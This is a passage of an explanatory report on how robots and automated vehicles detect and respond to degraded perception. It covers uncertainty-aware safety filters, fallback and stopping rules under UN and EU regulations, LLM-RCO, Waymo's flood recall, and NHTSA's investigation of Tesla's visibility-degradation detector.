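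where κ is a positive constant. The margin is now negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. Because V looks ahead, the filter steers away from uncertain states before it reaches them.

In a simulated car test with few examples near the obstacle, the share of unsafe states that the filter judged safe fell from 30% to 5%. From 181 difficult starting points, the car stayed safe in 82% of runs instead of 63%. A harder simulation required an arm to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The results over 1,000 starting positions were:

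| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty-aware, using disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Uncertainty-aware, using total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The uncertainty-aware filter allowed a third fewer failures than the original, but it intervened about five times as often. A version that measured total uncertainty, without separating disagreement from randomness in the outcome, prevented slightly more failures but left far more tasks unfinished.

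The researchers also tested the filter on a real arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse. The uncertainty-aware filter failed less often than the original, and a person controlling the arm could still make the careful tilting movements the game requires.

### Why the uncertainty may stay low in fog

The networks that measure u start from a latent state that the encoder computes. If fog hides a block and the encoder maps the image to a familiar scene without the block, the networks may all agree on the wrong outcome, as altered versions of a policy can.

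Training on foggy images could also remove the warning. If all five networks learn that a block in fog could be anywhere within 5 cm of its apparent position, their predictions are spread out but identical, so u is zero. The measure excludes this kind of uncertainty by design, to keep the filter from being too cautious about ordinary randomness. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter therefore considers the expected outcome rather than the worst one.

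The paper also warns that the filter itself can become unreliable if the robot starts with an unfamiliar image. The filter may then choose random or overconfident actions, or make the situation worse. To address this, the paper adds a rule: if the policy's action looks unsafe and the fallback action's u is above the threshold, the robot halts and a person should take over. In the Jenga task, a new block colour left the uncertainty low and the filter kept working, while much larger visual changes made the robot halt. These are only examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the robot halted when it should have.

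### When one fault defeats the policy and the filter

A filter adds the most protection when it fails at different times from the policy. If both use the same camera, a single fault can make the policy head for an obstacle and hide that obstacle from the filter. Such common-cause failures make the combined risk higher than it would be if the policy and filter failed independently at the same rates.

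Suppose 1% of a robot's episodes have badly blurred images:

| | Clear episodes | Blurred episodes | All episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy heads for an obstacle | 2% | 50% | 2.5% |
| The filter misses the obstacle | 5% | 80% | 5.8% |
| Both happen | 0.1% | 40% | 0.5% |

Collisions occur in 0.5% of episodes, three and a half times the rate of about 0.14% that multiplying the two overall rates would give. Four-fifths of the collisions come from the 1% of episodes with blur, so improving the filter on clear images would hardly change the collision rate.

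The safety designs differ in which parts they share with the policy. In four of ShieldVLA's five tasks, the critic started with a copy of the policy's image encoder. The attention-guided filter takes its target directly from the policy. In Nakamura and colleagues' simulated block task, the policy and the filter used the same encoder, so an encoder error would affect both even if the camera worked perfectly. AEGIS is more independent because it has its own networks and adds a depth view from behind the scene, but it still chooses the obstacle from the front camera's image.

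Most of the published tests couldn't show whether a camera fault would mislead both the policy and the filter. In the Jenga test, for example, the movements came from a recording, so a camera fault could have misled only the filter. A direct test would blur the policy's images, then the filter's, then both, and compare the collision rates.

### Which remedies researchers have measured

Giving the filter a separate sensor is the most direct remedy. The evidence for it so far comes mainly from policies and isolated cases, such as a thermal camera that helped a robot arm's policy in the dark and proximity sensors that detected a sheet of glass a depth camera had missed. None of the studies of AEGIS, the attention-guided filter and the two latent filters compared a filter that shares the policy's camera with one that has its own sensor.

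Proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions, doesn't depend on light, but it can't replace a missing camera view. In simulation, ActFovea used proprioception to detect camera faults and stop the arm. The latent filters also take it as an input on robot arms, but neither paper measured how much it helps when the images are bad.

Contact sensing works in complete darkness, but like the movement check in VLN-SAFE, it works only after the robot has touched something. Suppose an arm takes 20 ms to react to a contact and can brake at 5 m/s². At 0.5 m/s it moves another 3.5 cm before stopping, and at 0.1 m/s only 3 mm. Contact sensing can therefore limit the force on a hand if the arm is already moving slowly, but it can't keep the arm from knocking over a full glass.

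Seo and colleagues showed that caution under uncertainty reduces failures when a robot's actions lead to unfamiliar situations, and Yun and Azizan's adaptive margin reduced them in simulated fog. Faults that leave a familiar image are harder to detect. Keller and colleagues' uncertainty scores did a poor job of distinguishing frozen images from normal ones, so a filter that relied on such a score could continue as if the view were current.

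## Slowing, stopping and asking for help

An alarm about poor perception helps only if the agent then does something safer. This behaviour is its fallback, and it can range from keeping a wider margin to stopping completely. Every fallback still needs some information about the surroundings:

| Response | What the agent still has to know | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with a wider margin | How large the error can be now | The error exceeds the margin |
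| Slow down | How far away it can reliably detect obstacles | Traffic behind doesn't slow down, or the hazard is just as dangerous at low speed |
| Move to get a better view | Whether the space it moves into is free | It hits something on the way |
| Ask a person | Whether it can safely wait for a reply | The reply comes too late, or the person can't see either |
| Stop where it is | Whether this is a safe place to be stationary | Someone runs into it, or it falls or drops its load |
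| Go to a safer place first | What is ahead, beside and behind | It collides on the way |

Pulling over leaves a car in a safer place than stopping in its lane, but the car needs to see more to do it. Suppose a car at 25 m/s loses its cameras and brakes gently, at 4 m/s². It stops after 78 m, in just over six seconds. If its last clear image showed 100 m of empty road, it can probably stop in its lane without hitting anything. That image is useless for changing lanes, because a vehicle approaching from behind at 30 m/s covers almost 190 m in the same time. A car that tries milder responses first and keeps driving as fog thickens may therefore lose the option of pulling over.

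A robot arm can often get a better view easily. If glare blinds its wrist camera, turning the wrist a few degrees may be enough. The arm can also use its joint sensors to retrace the path it has just taken, since that space was free a moment ago. It should move slowly, in case someone has since put a hand there.

### Asking a person

KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues published in 2023 in *Robots That Ask For Help*, was an early method for deciding when a robot should ask a question. A language model plans the robot's actions, and conformal prediction sets the threshold for asking:

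1. The model lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability.
2. Engineers collect calibration tasks for which they know the correct action. For each task they record 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that action.
3. They set a threshold from these scores in the same way as for an alarm, here with an error target of 10%. If the threshold is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 25%.
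4. If one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the table holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model assigns them probabilities of 55% and 40%, both pass the threshold and the robot asks which one to use. If it assigns 85% and 10%, only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot takes it. On average, the actions that pass include the correct one at least 90% of the time, provided that new tasks resemble the calibration tasks.

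KnowNo addresses unclear instructions rather than unclear images. Its planner works from a written description of the objects in the scene, and its guarantee holds only if that description is correct. If glare hid the plastic bowl, the description would mention only the metal one, leaving the planner with a single sensible action. The robot would then put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking for help.

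A slow reply is a much bigger problem for a car than for a robot arm. If a remote operator needs 15 s to notice a request, look at the video and answer, an arm that can wait safely loses 15 s of work, but a car at 15 m/s travels 225 m. The car has to stop first or keep driving on its own perception while it waits. The operator may recognise an object that the software doesn't, but the video comes from the car's cameras, so the operator can't see through mud on the lens either.

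Fog can also make many cars request help at once. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes a minute, about 17 operators are busy on average. If each car sends ten requests an hour, about 167 are busy. In October 2026, the UK suggested that the UN group drafting automated-driving rules might develop requirements for cars that don't receive expected remote support, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

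### What the rules require of cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h, with a driver ready to take over. The system must detect conditions that shorten its sensor range and compensate for them, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. If bad weather or a fault prevents it from continuing, it must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

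This manoeuvre can't start until 10 s after the request, except after a severe failure. A single sensor failure counts as severe only if something else also makes the system unsafe. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in 10 s and another 163 m while braking. The regulation requires sensors that reach at least 150 m ahead at that speed, so the car may drive more than twice that range before the manoeuvre begins. It may slow down during the handover, but it still has to perceive the road well enough to drive.

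The car must stop in the place that minimises risk as far as the circumstances allow. If it can change lanes safely, that may be the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane, or follows "an appropriate trajectory" if it can't see the lane markings. Only systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre may drive faster than 60 km/h.

A lane change requires working sensors to the front, sides and rear. Under the regulation, a car that detects nothing behind it in the next lane must assume that a vehicle is approaching just beyond the range of its rear sensors, at up to 30 km/h above the speed limit and at most 160 km/h. Suppose fog has slowed the car to 60 km/h where the limit is 130 km/h. A vehicle at 160 km/h that brakes at 3 m/s² gets about 130 m closer before it matches the car's speed, even if it brakes immediately. For a move onto the hard shoulder, the car only has to assume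 a vehicle at 80 km/h in this case, which reduces the distance to about 5 m. A car in the slow lane may therefore still be able to reach the shoulder when a car in the fast lane is not permitted to change lanes.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for how vehicles that drive without anyone ready to take over reach the minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. The system must recognise the limits of its operational design domain, including fog, rain and light levels, and anticipate when it will exceed them. When it reaches a limit, it must stop in the safest possible place and warn any operator. A fault that doesn't significantly affect driving requires only a safe response, while one that prevents the system from driving also requires a stop. The vehicle may move off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that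 the cause of the stop has gone.

A remote operator may order the vehicle to stop or confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary, but may not drive it. After an emergency stop, the operator can ask the vehicle to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. These provisions come from the text adopted in 2022, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

Fog and glare often create a hazard even when no part is broken. A camera facing a low sun may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard, covers such cases under the "safety of the intended functionality". Manufacturers following it identify conditions that trigger these failures, reduce the risk from known conditions, and test for unknown ones. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular fallback. The EU regulation addresses much the same problems under "operational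 safety", which includes missed detections and disturbances from fog, rain and sunlight. Under Regulation 157, one perception error without a component failure should also not cause a hazardous event.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum has since approved rules for fully automated driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by an automotive security company, gives the adoption date as 24 June 2026. The new Regulation 185 covers systems with and without a person ready to take over, and calls the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) describe rules that rely less on fixed tests than on monitoring in service and the manufacturer's safety case, which is its documented argument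 that the system is safe.

Regulation 157 still matters because Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to the United Nations treaty record, Regulation 157 is dated 24 June 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021. If Regulation 185 takes as long, it will enter into force in January 2027. A proposed amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they already have approval under Regulation 185.

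The new rules don't specify where a car should stop. A proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that they specify when a car must reach a stopped state but not how. Its examples include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, and leaving the highway to drive to the nearest parking spot. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from the engineering standards body, would clarify that systems with and without a fallback user must both aim for a safe location after leaving their design domain. But the regulation doesn't define "safe location", so a car stopped in a fast lane could count as a successful fallback. SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out the missing definition in April and added that the draft didn't require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place.

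China's mandatory standard gives a clearer order of preference for where to stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car with a driver ready to take over should try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, and stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

### When stopping is dangerous

Two crashes in October 2025 show the danger of stopping on a fast road. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*, published in September 2026, describes a Tesla that stopped in the middle of a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, at about 3 a.m. and was hit by a pickup truck. Another stopped in the centre lane of a freeway in Seminole County, Florida, at about 9:25 p.m. and was also hit. A driver died in each crash. Electrek matched the crashes with redacted reports from Tesla suggesting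 that a driver-assistance system had been on within 30 seconds of impact. This doesn't establish why either car stopped. The cause could have been poor perception, a mechanical fault or an action by the driver.

Fog that makes an automated car stop also hides it from the traffic behind. A driver approaching at 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², needs 120 m to stop. If visibility is 100 m, the driver will see the stationary car too late to stop behind it.

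Driving slowly can be safer than stopping if the car can still see some distance ahead. The stopping-distance rule allows a car that reliably detects obstacles 14 m ahead to drive at 10 m/s on a dry road. The driver behind then needs only about 63 m to slow to its speed. The car could continue to the next exit with its hazard lights on, although in thick fog the driver behind may not see it from 63 m away.

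Traffic is slower on city streets, but a stopped fleet can still block them. A power outage in San Francisco in 2025 caused Waymo cars to halt in the middle of streets, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). In April 2026, at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city.

A drone has to measure its position to stop and hover in one place. Without satellite positioning or a usable camera image, it may drift with the wind. At 1 m/s, it drifts 60 m in a minute while its battery drains. Landing immediately is safe only if the ground below is clear, which is hard to check when perception is poor. If the drone cuts its motors at a height of 50 m, it hits the ground at about 31 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Operators can choose landing sites before the flight, but the drone still needs a reliable position to reach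 them.

A humanoid robot falls over if it cuts power to its motors, so a safe stop has to leave the balance controller running. If a 1.7 m tall robot topples like a rigid pole, its head hits the floor at about 7 m/s. The robot can balance in the dark using the sensors in its joints and body, but it has to check that nobody is underneath before it crouches or sits down.

When a robot arm is holding a load over a person, the danger depends on how the arm stops. Some grippers let go when they lose power, and a load that falls 1 m lands at about 4.4 m/s. If the arm freezes with its grip closed, the load stays up but the person is still underneath. An arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped. It should instead release the pressure or back away slowly, which it can do using force and joint sensors even if its camera has failed.

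### LLM-RCO and guessing what is hidden

Because stopping can be dangerous, Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, tried to keep a car moving cautiously when it loses part of its view. Their system, LLM-RCO, takes over from the normal driving network and works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model studies recent images from three cameras and guesses what the missing area hides and how it is moving.
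2. A language model plans a short series of actions. It can drive on cautiously, or stop, observe and then move. Each action comes with a condition that must hold before the car carries it out.
3. A rule-based check compares the missing areas from one frame to the next. If their number or position has changed too much, the system makes a new plan. If the missing areas and detected road users together cover more than 5% of the image, the check reports an immediate hazard.
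4. A language model sets limits on the car's control to suit the weather, light and traffic.

Hu and colleagues tested it in the CARLA simulator on 36 routes with two driving networks, InterFuser and TransFuser. They masked one type of object at a time in the camera images. The table gives driving scores out of 100, which fall with each collision or violation:

| Hidden objects | InterFuser alone | With LLM-RCO | TransFuser alone | With LLM-RCO |
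|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | – | 13.2 | – |
| Traffic lights | 27.4 | 30.7 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Stop signs | 21.2 | 21.2 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Pedestrians | 15.1 | 20.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Bicycles | 36.5 | 41.8 | 6.5 | 9.1 |

LLM-RCO recovered only a small part of the points InterFuser lost to masking. With pedestrians hidden, it regained about 5 of the 56 points lost, and results varied by about 5 points between runs. The scores for hidden traffic lights and stop signs didn't count red-light or stop-sign violations, so a car lost no points for driving through a red light it couldn't see.

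In one comparison, with hidden two-wheelers and a time limit, the rule-based check raised TransFuser's score more than the guesses did. The score rose from 5.0 to 9.2 with the planner, to 15.3 with the guesses added, to 26.5 with the check, and to 27.1 with the limits from step 4. All four steps together raised InterFuser's score by only 1.6 points. The study doesn't compare LLM-RCO with a simple rule such as slowing to walking pace, so its results can't establish that a car needs a language model for this task.

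The test also made the guessing easier than it would be on a road. Software masked an area only when it contained one of the chosen objects, so a missing area always meant that something important was there, a clue that mud on a lens wouldn't give. LLM-RCO took control whenever the masking began, so it didn't have to detect the fault. The simulator's clock also didn't count the models' computing time, so the results don't show whether an answer would arrive soon enough in real traffic.

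Without special training, the models predicted hidden traffic lights and stop signs well but did poorly on pedestrians and bicycles. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on 53,895 short clips with missing areas, and it predicted both more accurately than two larger general-purpose models. Average accuracy can still mask a dangerous weakness. If a dirty patch hides a pedestrian in one of every 200 images, a model that always predicts "empty" is right 99.5% of the time but misses every hidden pedestrian.

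The 5% rule has a similar weakness because it measures area in the image instead of distance. With a camera of 1,280 × 720 pixels and a 100° view, an adult's outline alone doesn't fill 5% of the image until the adult is about 2.3 m away. On a dry road, a car can stop in that distance only if it is driving at 11 km/h or less. It would be safer to let the guesses only add caution, so that a car slows down if the model predicts there may be a cyclist but doesn't speed up if it predicts the area is empty.

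### Waymo's flooding recall

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars could detect a hazard and still not respond strongly enough. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that they had detected as possibly impassable, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. On 20 April, an empty car detected such water on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio that month.

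Slowing down works well in fog because it gives the car time to detect an obstacle and stop. Deep water is impassable at any speed, so slowing down helps only if the car uses the extra time to find out how deep the water is, or stops before reaching it. Sensors that detect the water's surface may not measure its depth. Stopping for every wet patch would block traffic, but a car that enters water of unknown depth risks losing control.

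On 20 April, Waymo applied an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain but didn't change how the cars respond to water, so they relied more on weather information and less on their own response to a flood.

On 20 May, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Waymo paused its service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had already been without service since late April. The company uses alerts from the US National Weather Service to decide where to operate, but the car reached the water before the agency issued any flash-flood alert.

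## The US investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

A warning that a car's cameras are impaired helps only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. The fullest public record of how such a warning system performs on real roads comes from the US regulator NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while supervised by a driver, who has to take over when the cameras can't see well enough.

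Tesla used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, when it began switching to cameras alone. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla then developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is a runtime monitor that is meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras, and then warn the driver.

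Tesla hasn't published its detection algorithm. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks about training data and classification thresholds for a "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and a "Vision Failsafe Ranker", so the detector probably includes a trained image classifier. The investigation covers only conditions that the car can't clear by itself, which may exclude ordinary rain, because the car has wipers, and darkness, because it has headlights.

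### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened its first inquiry on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which cars using FSD entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). The inquiry covered about 2.4 million cars.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a step that could lead it to seek a recall, according to Bloomberg News. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars, including newer models, and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

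NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined the suspected defect as a failure of FSD to fully detect reduced visibility or respond appropriately to it. The suspected defect is now defined as a failure of the degradation detector to recognise the problem and warn the driver appropriately. Under the newer definition, a car that drives badly in fog doesn't have the defect if it warns the driver appropriately.

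In addition, NHTSA now counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before it, compared with 30 seconds in the first request. The shorter period could exclude a crash in which FSD handed control to the driver in thick fog 20 seconds before impact.

### Warnings that came too late

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, NHTSA found that FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

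This looks like a common-cause failure, because FSD and the detector rely on the same cameras. If glare defeats both, the driver gets no warning.

The public documents don't give the time between each alert and the crash, but a calculation shows how much a few seconds matter. Suppose a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle and FSD doesn't brake. The driver reacts 1.5 s after the alert and brakes at 6 m/s².

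| Alert, in seconds before the car would hit the vehicle without braking | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 90 km/h |
| 2 s | 78 km/h |
| 3 s | 48 km/h |
| 3.6 s | The car just stops in time |

A driver who has been looking away may need longer to react. With a reaction time of 2.5 s, the alert would have to come 4.6 s ahead. The driver also has to see what to brake for, which may be impossible in the same fog.

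Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA. According to NHTSA, Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed.

That is weak evidence that the update works. An earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it, and Tesla may have used some of these crashes to design the update. Even on Tesla's analysis, the other six would probably have happened much the same way. NHTSA is concerned about the updated detector as well as the original, although in March 2026 it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

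### Nine crashes don't give a failure rate

NHTSA began its investigation with crashes, so its file doesn't include cases where the detector warned the driver in time. Suppose cars using FSD enter 10,000 dangerous patches of fog, and the detector gives a timely warning in 9,900. If nine of the remaining 100 end in a crash, the detector has failed in every recorded crash even though it worked 99% of the time. A much worse detector could produce the same nine crashes if drivers usually noticed the fog themselves.

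Calculating a crash rate for poor visibility would require the number of miles that cars drove with FSD in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage by weather, so even a complete answer wouldn't be enough to calculate that rate.

The crash count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes involving FSD, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) describes a separate audit concerning numerous Tesla crash reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes.

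People without driver assistance also crash in fog and glare, and NHTSA's documents don't compare their crash rate with FSD's. Tesla often describes FSD as far safer than human driving in general. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. Neither the claim nor the criticism shows how FSD compares with people in poor visibility. A comparison would have to account for the supervising driver, who had a chance to prevent each of these crashes.

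### The alert that lost its chime

In 2024, Tesla made its visibility warning less intrusive. According to the news site Drive Tesla Canada, the old message read "Full Self-Driving may be degraded. Bad weather detected" and came with a chime. An owner in Oregon complained that the chime would make FSD unusable from autumn to spring. Tesla North's *Tesla Owner Criticizes FSD Rain Chime; Fix Coming in Update* (2024) describes the sound as "literally non-stop" when rain blocked the cameras or the sun shone into them.

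On 26 October 2024, nine days after NHTSA opened its inquiry, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, promised a fix. Not Tesla App's *Tesla Adds New UI When FSD Camera View is Obstructed* reports that the redesigned warning, which reached drivers in November, was clearer and more specific. NHTSA describes a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. The agency doesn't identify the software version, but the dates suggest that these changes were part of the same redesign.

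The owner who complained said the truck had driven fine, but the warnings may still have been correct, because a camera with a shorter range does no harm until it misses something on the road. However, a chime that sounds throughout a wet drive can't alert the driver when conditions become much worse. Tesla North found the chime annoying but thought it probably helped drivers stay alert.

With the sound removed, the yellow message works only if the driver looks at the screen, and a driver in fog should be looking at the road. Tesla could have kept the chime for severe loss of visibility and used the silent message for milder cases. NHTSA has asked for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise the need to take over, but no such study is public.

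### What false braking cost

A second NHTSA inquiry gives some idea of what happens when a car acts on false alarms. It covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 that sometimes braked for no visible reason, which drivers call phantom braking. NHTSA opened the inquiry in February 2022 and announced its closure on 2 July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

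NHTSA's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), is dated 29 June. It counts reports from about 25,900 vehicles, or 3.7% of those covered, and no collisions. In a typical complaint, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Drivers saw nothing ahead to explain the braking, and many reported sunny weather with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

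A rough calculation helps explain why there were no collisions. If a car slows by 15 mph and the driver behind does the same 1.5 s later, the gap between them shrinks by about 10 m. A driver following two seconds behind at 30 m/s has a gap of 60 m, which is ample. A driver only 10 m behind could hit the car in front, so frequent false braking would still be a risk in dense traffic.

In some of Tesla's data, false braking seems to have become more common around mid-2021, when the company switched from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This is some evidence against Musk's argument that extra sensors make a car less safe by disagreeing with the cameras. But NHTSA doesn't conclude that the switch caused the increase, and it notes that complaints also rose around recalls, news coverage and the opening of the inquiry.

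Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry because the demonstrated hazard was low, and states that the closure isn't a finding that no defect exists.

A car that brakes less often for shadows may also miss more real obstacles, but in the closing document NHTSA gives no figures on missed obstacles before and after the 2022 updates. In the FSD investigation, NHTSA asks for this kind of comparison, though only for braking linked to reduced visibility and for updates released since April 2023.

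The two inquiries can't support a precise comparison between the harm from false alarms and the harm from missed ones, because they cover different cars, systems and kinds of error. The phantom braking inquiry found no collisions among thousands of reports, while the other includes a death. But phantom braking usually lasted a few seconds in clear weather. A car that wrongly classified its cameras as blind might stop completely, which is far more dangerous on a fast road.

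### What NHTSA asked Tesla to measure

The information request of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests, and together they amount to a test plan for a degradation detector. These are the main measurements that NHTSA wants:

| Part of the system | Information requested |
|---|---|
| Speed of detection | Time from when an obscuration first comes into view until the system recognises it |
| Speed of warning | Time from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until FSD switches off |
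| Accuracy | True and false positives and negatives for both versions of the detector |
| Threshold | The confidence value that triggers each alert, and the reasons for any changes |
| Camera range | Maximum distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| Speed measurement | Accuracy of other road users' relative speed in the same conditions |
| Training data | Number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust |
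| Alert design | Colour, volume, duration and whether the driver can dismiss it |
| Crash record | Number and type of alerts, time from the last alert to the crash, and speed at impact |

The delays add up. If the detector takes 2 s to recognise fog and another second to issue an alert, and the driver takes 1.5 s to react, a car at 25 m/s travels about 113 m before the driver brakes. Engineers would also need to know how long the slowest detections take, because an average delay could hide the dangerous cases. NHTSA asks whether the car slows or steers before FSD switches off. Either action could make up for some of the delay.

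Under the stopping-distance rule, camera range limits how fast the car can safely drive. NHTSA asks Tesla to state the visibility or fog density at which it measured each range. Without this, a claim that the cameras detect a car at 80 m "in fog" would mean little, because fog can be light or so thick that a driver can barely see the bonnet.

The accuracy figures would be easier to interpret if Tesla gave them separately for fog, glare and dust, since a detector could have a good average and still miss most glare. NHTSA also asks Tesla to describe any reduced-visibility conditions that the system can't recognise. That answer may matter most to a driver, who can't rely on an alert in those conditions.

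### "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting

The documents that Tesla gave NHTSA in the first inquiry included one titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The agency has asked Tesla for the related emails, technical reports and test records, and for an explanation of how the document relates to any design changes.

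The document isn't public, and its title doesn't show that Tesla knew radar would have prevented these crashes. Radar could plausibly have helped where FSD missed a vehicle ahead, but perhaps less with the pedestrian, since people reflect radar weakly. NHTSA has also asked for any tests Tesla ran in poor visibility before and after it dropped radar. Those results would be better evidence than the title, especially if Tesla tested both systems on the same roads in the same conditions.

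Tesla addresses glare with what it calls direct photon counting. According to NHTSA, Tesla told investors in April 2025 that this was a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. Tesla hasn't published a technical description. If the term means that the neural network receives the camera's raw light measurements instead of a processed image, the method could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards.

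Even so, raw measurements couldn't recover detail from saturated pixels or undo the effects of stray light, fog or dust. "Eliminates" is therefore much stronger than the physics supports, unless Tesla has also changed how the camera captures light. NHTSA has asked which cars have the feature, whether it would have improved detection in each crash, and whether Tesla changed the detector's thresholds because of it. If Tesla made the detector less sensitive to glare because it expected the cameras to work despite it, overestimating the feature's benefits would also lead to fewer warnings.

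### What Tesla has told drivers and the regulator

Tesla's public messages about bad weather conflict. Its support page *Troubleshooting Alerts* lists fog, rain, snow and bright light among the reasons that its Autosteer feature may be temporarily unavailable. On social media, however, Tesla has written that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk replied to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it "can operate in all conditions".

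NHTSA lists these two posts among 15 examples of Tesla's messages and asks whether each is accurate. The posts matter to the investigation because drivers decide when to switch FSD on. In the 2024 request, NHTSA noted that the drivers in the first four crashes may not have known they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. A driver who believes FSD works in all conditions has less reason to switch it off in fog and may take a yellow warning less seriously.

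Most of Tesla's detailed defence isn't public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first response secret permanently. It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later response has no public version. Outsiders therefore can't check how Tesla concluded that its update might have affected three crashes.

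Tesla's answers to the July 2026 request were originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and false braking. The answers on detection delays, camera range, detector accuracy and the missing chime were still due in August. None of the answers appears to be public. As of early December 2026, the investigation still seems to be open, with no recall announced.
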